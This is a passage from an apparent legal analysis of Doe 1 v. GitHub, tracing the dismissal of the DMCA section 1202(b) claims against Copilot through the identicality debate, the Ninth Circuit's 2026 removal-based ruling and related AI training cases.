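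Tigar allowed the plaintiffs to amend the claim "out of abundance of caution" but doubted that new facts would help. They also asked for permission to seek reconsideration. Tigar refused in April because they had not shown reasonable diligence in bringing the request, according to Law360's *Judge Won't Rethink Dismissal Ruling in GitHub AI Copyright Suit* (2024).

### June 2024: the Carlini study and the duplicate filter

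The plaintiffs filed their second amended complaint on 25 January 2024. It repeated the tests of their own code and added two arguments that identical copying was likely.

The plaintiffs argued that GitHub would not need the duplicate filter unless Copilot produced verbatim copies. They also objected that users can turn the filter off, while the programmers who wrote the code have no say. Tigar was not persuaded, because the plaintiffs had not explained why Copilot would produce verbatim copies in normal operation, or why these would be more than "short and common boilerplate functions". He also reasoned that the existence of a filter did not make Copilot any more likely to reproduce the plaintiffs' own work.

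The last point is the strongest. The plaintiffs had a better case than Tigar allowed on whether Copilot reproduces code in normal operation, because they had quoted GitHub's statement that matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. A small percentage of a very large number of suggestions is still a lot of matches, but GitHub's figure does not show whose code those matches contain.

The other argument relied on the study by Carlini and colleagues, which found that larger models memorise more. GitHub was moving Copilot to GPT-4, which was larger than the earlier Codex-based model, so the plaintiffs expected verbatim copying to increase. Tigar replied that the study was "not exclusively focused on Codex or Copilot" and did not concern the plaintiffs' works. His first point understates the problem, because the study did not test Codex or Copilot. Its results on other models make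 the plaintiffs' prediction plausible, but it also found that size did not reliably predict memorisation across model families.

Tigar then used the study against the plaintiffs. He quoted its statement that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations" and emits it mostly when the prompt is a long excerpt similar to its training data, and he presented this as the study's conclusion. But Carlini and colleagues had written that Copilot "reportedly" behaves this way, citing Ziegler. The court was therefore relying on a second-hand account of research by GitHub, one of the defendants, and the part about long excerpts nearly reverses what Ziegler found.

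This mistake affected how much could be inferred from the plaintiffs' failure, in Tigar's view, to obtain an identical copy. If long excerpts make Copilot copy, the plaintiffs had failed even with the most favourable method available. Their failure is weaker evidence of how often Copilot copies other people's code if it mostly does so in nearly empty files. But a correct reading of Ziegler would probably not have changed the outcome for these plaintiffs, because the code that Copilot recited in that study was widespread and they had described at least some of theirs as unique.

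Tigar also agreed with OpenAI that the plaintiffs had not identified "even a single example of Copilot producing an identical copy". The order again does not discuss Doe 5's alleged verbatim result. On 24 June 2024, Tigar dismissed the section 1202(b) claim with prejudice, so the plaintiffs could not amend it again. The order became public after the parties agreed that nothing in it needed redacting, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub*.

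### Does the copy have to be identical?

Under a strict identicality requirement, someone who deleted the notice from Jane Roe's file could escape section 1202(b) just by renaming `clamp` to `limit` before publishing the result.

The plaintiffs' best argument against the identicality requirement is that section 1202(b) does not contain the word "identical". Congress used "identical copy" in an exemption for libraries and schools in the neighbouring section 1201, and courts generally presume that such differences are deliberate. In the Joseph Saveri Law Firm's petition, the plaintiffs add that the legislative history never mentions the requirement. Programmers also sometimes write copyright management information into the code, for instance by putting an author's name in a variable name, so removing it changes the code.

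Tigar's orders cite earlier decisions for the requirement but offer little reasoning of their own. The best argument for it rests on the word "remove", since a notice can only be removed from something that had one. If a new work merely resembles an old one, its author may have written it from scratch, in which case leaving out the older author's name removes nothing. Without such a limit, almost any unattributed imitation could lead to a claim for statutory damages under section 1202(b). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later defended the requirement as a way of keeping section 1202 to its core purpose (EFF 2025).

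That argument supports requiring removal better than it supports requiring identicality. Someone can remove a notice and then edit the work, as with `limit`, and a language model can generate an identical function without anyone deleting a notice from it. The identicality requirement is also vague about how much has to match. If the entire file must match, almost no Copilot suggestion could qualify. If a single function or test is enough, the court should have addressed Doe 5's example.

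District courts disagreed about the requirement, sometimes within the same district:

| Decision | District | Year | Identical copy required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frost-Tsuji Architects v. Highway Inn* | Hawaii | 2015 | Yes |
| *Kirk Kara v. Western Stone & Metal* | Central California | 2020 | Yes |
| *ADR International v. Institute for Supply Management* | Southern Texas | 2023 | No |
| *Oracle v. Rimini Street* | Nevada | 2023 | No |
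| *Beijing Meishe v. TikTok* | Northern California | July 2024 | No |
| *Andersen v. Stability AI* | Northern California | August 2024 | Yes |
| *Real World Media v. Daily Caller* | District of Columbia | August 2024 | No |

Tigar relied mainly on *Kirk Kara*, where the court found no violation because the works were similar but not identical, and on *Frost-Tsuji*, a dispute over architectural drawings. The plaintiffs, following the judge in *ADR*, argued that the cases cited in *Kirk Kara*, including *Frost-Tsuji*, had never required the works to be identical. Their petition is inconsistent on this point, because it also lists *Frost-Tsuji* among the decisions in line with Tigar's.

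The judge in *Oracle* reasoned that requiring an exact copy would "weaken the statute's intended protections". In *Beijing Meishe*, the claim went ahead even though the code was only "strikingly similar" to the original, with small typographical changes and altered CMI. Both cases involved software, which makes them closer to the Copilot dispute than a case about drawings. But in both, the plaintiff claimed that a competitor had taken existing code and edited it, so there was a notice to remove. *Andersen*, which concerned AI image generators, is closer to the Copilot dispute in that respect. The judge in that case agreed with Tigar while calling the issue unsettled.

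### The appeal certificate and the contract claims

Plaintiffs normally cannot appeal until a case ends. A district judge can certify an earlier appeal if the order involves a controlling question of law, there is substantial ground for disagreement about it, and an immediate answer may end the litigation sooner. The plaintiffs asked for certification in July 2024, and Tigar granted it on 27 September in the *Order Granting Motion to Certify Order for Interlocutory Appeal* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). He knew of no appeals court that had ruled on identicality, and he considered the split among district courts good evidence of substantial disagreement.

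The certified question was whether paragraphs (1) and (3) of section 1202(b) impose an identicality requirement. The Ninth Circuit could answer it without deciding how often Copilot copies code. The law firm Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that AI companies would probably have to change how they handle copyright management information in training data and outputs if the answer was no.

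Tigar also paused the district court case until the Ninth Circuit decided the appeal. The parties had barely begun exchanging evidence, and they might have to repeat the work if the Ninth Circuit revived the DMCA claim. The plaintiffs had complained that only the defendants knew what was in the training data and when they had collected it, and the stay meant the plaintiffs would have to wait to find out.

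Two contract claims remained, one against all the defendants for breach of the open-source licences and one against GitHub alone for selling licensed material. OpenAI had sought to dismiss the first, arguing that attribution is a condition of the licence, so ignoring it is copyright infringement and not a breach of contract. Tigar thought OpenAI was probably right that attribution is a condition, but held that a copyright owner can choose which of the two to sue for. OpenAI also argued that it was not responsible for what GitHub did with Copilot. Tigar rejected this because the plaintiffs had alleged a joint venture and Copilot needed Codex to work.

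The contract claims are worth less than the DMCA claim. They carry no statutory damages, and in June Tigar ruled out punitive damages and any recovery of the defendants' profits through unjust enrichment. The plaintiffs would have to prove what they lost when Copilot reproduced code that they gave away for free. However, the contract claims do not depend on identical copying. The plaintiffs' admission that Copilot mostly modifies code helped defeat their DMCA claim, but it is much less of a problem under licences that also cover modified versions.

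## The appeal and the Ninth Circuit ruling of September 2026

The question Tigar had certified was whether paragraphs (1) and (3) of section 1202(b) apply only to identical copies. On appeal, the defendants focused instead on whether a program that writes out a function without its copyright notice has "removed" the notice at all. The Ninth Circuit decided the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) claim on that ground.

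### The briefs

The plaintiffs filed their opening brief on 9 April 2025. They mainly argued, as they had before Tigar, that neither the text nor the purpose of section 1202(b) limits it to identical copies. *Coders Push Back On DMCA Identicality Ruling In AI Case* (Mealey's, 2025) reports their fallback argument that, even if copies did have to be identical, the defendants had trained their models on exact copies of the plaintiffs' code and had removed the copyright management information (CMI). This input theory had played little part in the case until then.

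GitHub and Microsoft filed one brief and OpenAI another, both on 11 July. The defendants now called the identicality requirement a strawman. They argued that section 1202(b) applies only if someone removes or alters CMI in an existing work. They also argued that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue over the training or over code that Copilot might emit in future.

"Strawman" was an odd word for a rule that Tigar had adopted at the defendants' urging. The plaintiffs replied in the *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025), filed on 2 September, that the defendants had conceded the only issue on appeal and had waived their new theory by not raising it earlier. The first point was fair, but the second was weak because the defendants had already argued in 2023 that leaving CMI out is not the same as removing it, and Tigar had dismissed the distinction as semantic.

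The concession did not guarantee the plaintiffs a win either. The Supreme Court held in *Yamaha Motor Corp. v. Calhoun* (1996) that a court hearing this kind of appeal can review the whole order, so it can uphold the order for a reason outside the certified question.

### The outside groups

*Doe 1 v. Github*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists six briefs from amici curiae, outsiders who advise a court on a case. One supported the plaintiffs, four supported the defendants, and one, from a trade group for app developers, supported neither side.

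The Authors Guild and three publishing associations backed the plaintiffs. One of the three, STM, which represents scientific publishers, said the groups argued that the identicality requirement conflicts with the wording and purpose of section 1202 and with treaties the United States has signed.

On the other side, EFF (2025) and the advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed turning the DMCA into a general right of attribution. Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), two technology industry groups, made a similar argument in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), warning that people who adapt or share digital content could face claims too, not just AI developers. Authors Alliance (2025) supported the defendants but took a position closer to Tigar's, arguing that section 1202(b) covers exact copies and large excerpts but not new adaptations or lawful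 uses. A group of intellectual property professors also backed the defendants.

### The hearing in February 2026

Judges Sidney Thomas and Eric Miller of the Ninth Circuit and Stanley Blumenfeld, a district judge from Los Angeles, heard the appeal in San Francisco on 11 February 2026. Courthouse News' *AI companies urge Ninth Circuit to make copyright decisions clear* describes the judges as sceptical that the plaintiffs had shown an injury. Miller told the plaintiffs' lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, that his clients needed a "nonspeculative, realistic possibility" of Copilot reproducing their code without attribution.

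Miller also asked where the plaintiffs would draw the line between copying and permissible use. Panuccio answered that the long-standing test in copyright law is whether someone has copied enough, and whether they took the heart of the expression. That test is workable for infringement, but it doesn't explain what counts as removing a notice, and the plaintiffs had not sued for infringement.

The defendants' lawyers focused on removal. Christopher Cariello, for GitHub, said that "stripping is an act" and argued that the plaintiffs had to allege the mechanism behind it. Lisa Blatt, for OpenAI, asked the judges not to "just fix half the problem" by ruling on identicality alone. She wanted them to instruct the lower courts that section 1202 creates no right of attribution, a point the plaintiffs accepted.

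Panuccio did describe a mechanism, saying that the defendants had trained the programs "to ignore or remove the CMI". This could mean that engineers deleted notices from the training files, or that they left the files intact and trained the model not to print notices. Only deleting notices from the files is plainly removal from an existing copy.

### Miller's opinion

The panel affirmed the dismissal on 16 September 2026, in an opinion by Miller. It first addressed standing, the issue that had seemed to trouble the judges most in February. According to court staff's summary of the opinion, the plaintiffs had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. Tigar had let them seek an injunction on the same ground in 2023.

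The panel then rejected the output theory. Miller recounted the plaintiffs' allegations that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies of its training code, that this becomes more likely as the model grows, and that it had reproduced "essentially verbatim" copies of their own code. He also relied on the complaint's description of Copilot as a model that finds statistical patterns in code and uses them to produce the most likely completion of a prompt. Miller concluded that such a tool does not remove or alter CMI from a copy of an existing work, but instead creates new works "that never contained that information".

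The panel, as quoted in CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), read the statute to require plaintiffs to allege that the defendants "removed or altered CMI from copies of existing protected works". Alleging that a similar or derivative work lacks the CMI is not enough "without facts showing its removal or alteration".

Under the panel's rule, the distinction that Tigar had called semantic in 2023 became decisive. His silence about Doe 5's allegedly verbatim example mattered less, because a verbatim match would not have saved the claim by itself.

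The panel held that the plaintiffs had forfeited the right to raise the input theory by not doing so properly in time, so it did not decide whether the theory is valid. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the plaintiffs had not given sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue it. Their focus on outputs since the first complaint hurt their case, because a rule about removal from existing copies suits the input theory much better than the output theory.

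### Identicality after the ruling

The panel's rule depends on what someone did to a copy rather than on whether two texts match, so it differs from an identicality requirement, although the defendants won under both. As CCIA acknowledges, a work that is only substantially similar to the original can still violate section 1202(b), and the similarity can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the CMI.

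Suppose a company's program contains Jane Roe's `clamp` function, including her spelling mistakes and an unused variable, but not her notice. Even if nobody saw an employee delete the notice, the shared oddities suggest that an employee started from her file, and a court could infer that the notice was there at the start. The same oddities in a model's output suggest that her file was in the training data, but not that anyone deleted a notice, because the model could produce the function without anyone deleting one.

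The rule probably would not change the results of some earlier cases. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* and *Beijing Meishe v. TikTok*, the plaintiffs accused a competitor of taking and editing their code, which is the kind of act the panel requires.

### Three ways to lose a copyright notice

The table applies both rules to Jane Roe's file. It assumes that the person responsible has the knowledge that section 1202(b) requires.

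| What happens | Strict identicality requirement | The panel's rule | Did the panel decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person copies the file and deletes the header | Violation | Violation | No, but it follows closely from the rule |
| The person also renames `clamp` to `limit` | No violation | Violation | No, this is an inference |
| A model emits the function word for word without the header | Possible violation | No violation without facts showing removal | Yes, on the facts alleged in *Doe* |
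| A developer strips the header before training | Probable violation | Probable violation | No, the plaintiffs forfeited the theory |

Someone who deletes the header is easier to judge than someone who copies only the function's three lines into their own project. The second person leaves the notice behind without deleting it from anything. The result is the same for Jane Roe, but it is unclear whether a court would call this removal. If it would not, a copyist could avoid section 1202(b) by never copying the header. If copying without the notice does count as removal, the plaintiffs could ask why a model that reproduces the same three lines is different.

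Paragraph (3) can apply to a distributor who did not personally remove the CMI. But the sentence that CCIA quotes refers to removal by "defendants", so read literally, it would protect someone who knowingly distributes a file that another person stripped of its CMI. The panel probably did not intend this, since the *Doe* plaintiffs accused the same companies of both removing CMI and distributing the code.

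The panel was hardest on the plaintiffs over word-for-word output. In a March 2026 law review note, Bersh had proposed an identicality requirement for language models because it would limit liability to outputs that exactly match the training data. Bersh argued that in those cases the removal of CMI is clear and it was technically possible for the developer to avoid it. The panel did not treat an exact match as proof of removal. Its rule therefore protects model developers more than the identicality requirement that the plaintiffs had appealed to overturn. The rule also makes the duplication rate nearly irrelevant to this claim, because the output theory would still lack an act of removal even if Copilot copied code in half of its suggestions instead of 1%.

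Stripping headers before training looks like removal in the ordinary sense, because the developer turns a file with a notice into a copy without one. Intent is harder to determine, since a developer might remove licence headers because they are repetitive and models memorise them easily, without expecting this to help anyone infringe. Fair use could also defeat the claim. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over the use of their books for training, Chhabria (2025), a district judge in San Francisco, reasoned that a company cannot intend to assist infringement if the use it means to assist is fair and the company believes it is fair. Other judges need not follow that ruling, but its reasoning would defeat many input claims wherever training is fair use.

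District courts had already begun ruling on such claims before the *Doe* ruling. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that a judge let music publishers proceed after they alleged that Anthropic had chosen training algorithms that removed CMI from song lyrics. In August 2026, another California judge dismissed a 3D artist's claim that Meta had removed CMI from art used for training, but let the artist try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

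Coding agents could raise the issue again in a different form. An agent can copy an existing file into a project and edit it. If it deletes the header along the way, the case is closer to the first row of the table than to the third, because the agent has removed the notice from a copy that had one. The *Doe* opinion concerns a model that completes code from statistical patterns, and it does not settle who would be responsible for the removal or whose knowledge would count.

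### Is a memorised function already a copy?

The strongest objection to the ruling is that a model that has memorised a function already contains a copy of it. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which it can be reproduced, directly or with the help of a machine. A disk that holds a model's parameters arguably fits that definition. If the right prompt makes the model print the function `clamp` every time, the function is stored in the parameters in some form, even though nobody can identify which ones encode it. The output would then be reproduced from a stored copy, and it would be strange to call it a new work.

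Miller based his answer on the plaintiffs' own account of the technology, which described a program that predicts likely code from patterns. He accepted that account as true, as a court must when it considers a motion to dismiss. His statement that Copilot creates new works is therefore a conclusion about this complaint, not an evidentiary finding that models never contain copies.

The objection weakens the phrase "new works" more than it weakens the result. Suppose the parameters contain both Jane Roe's function and her header. When the model prints only the function, the header remains in the parameters, so the developer has not removed it from the stored copy. The plaintiffs would have to argue that printing part of a stored work removes the rest from the printed copy. This is the same dispute as in the case of the person who pastes only three lines.

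If the parameters instead contain only the function, there are three possible explanations for the missing header. The developer may have stripped it, which would be an input claim. The model may have failed to memorise it. Or it may have been missing from many of the training files because other programmers had copied the function without it. This last explanation is quite likely for the code that models memorise best, since that code exists in hundreds of versions. It could support a claim under paragraph (3), but only if the developer knew about the earlier removals.

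A future plaintiff could still build a stronger case than the Does by testing whether a model has memorised both their function and its header, then looking for evidence that the developer trained it to leave the header out. Whether that would count as removing CMI from an existing copy remains open. The *Doe* plaintiffs made a similar allegation about Copilot, but Tigar paused the case before they could gather much evidence.

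### Since September 2026

EFF and CCIA, which had both supported the defendants, welcomed the ruling. Mullin (2026), writing for EFF in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, fairly described the court as having stopped an attempt to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability. CCIA's headline that the Ninth Circuit "saves AI training" goes too far, because the panel did not rule on the training claim or on fair use. The article itself is more careful and notes that AI-generated code can still lead to liability under copyright law or the DMCA.

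The opinion binds federal district courts in the Ninth Circuit's nine western states, including California, where many AI companies have their headquarters. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow it, including those in Texas and Washington, D.C., that have declined to require identical copies.

The day after the ruling, Anthropic told Eumi Lee, the judge in the music publishers' case, that *Doe* supported its request for summary judgment (a decision on the evidence without a trial) on their DMCA claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The ruling should help Anthropic against any argument that Claude violates section 1202(b) merely by printing lyrics without the songwriter's name. It helps less against the allegation that survived in 2025, which concerns the removal of copyright management information during training.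 For that allegation, the publishers need evidence that Anthropic removed the information from copies of the lyrics.

Fair use may matter more than *Doe* in that case. The publishers want a ruling that Anthropic infringed 499 lyrics and that its copying was not fair use, while Anthropic argues that training a general-purpose model is transformative. If Anthropic wins that argument and Lee adopts Chhabria's reasoning, the DMCA claim over training could also fail. As of mid-October 2026, Lee had not decided the motions and had scheduled a hearing for 21 October.

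The plaintiffs in *Doe* had 14 days to ask the Ninth Circuit for a rehearing, unless the court extended the deadline. There appear to be no news reports of such a request. If they did not make one, they have until 15 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, unless that deadline is extended.

The two contract claims were not part of the appeal and are still before Tigar, who had paused them only until the Ninth Circuit ruled. The distinction between removing a notice and leaving one out, which defeated the DMCA claim, should matter much less there, because leaving out a notice can breach a licence. The plaintiffs still have to prove their losses and show that the licences bound the defendants when they used the code, and that Copilot's suggestions contain enough of that code to require attribution.
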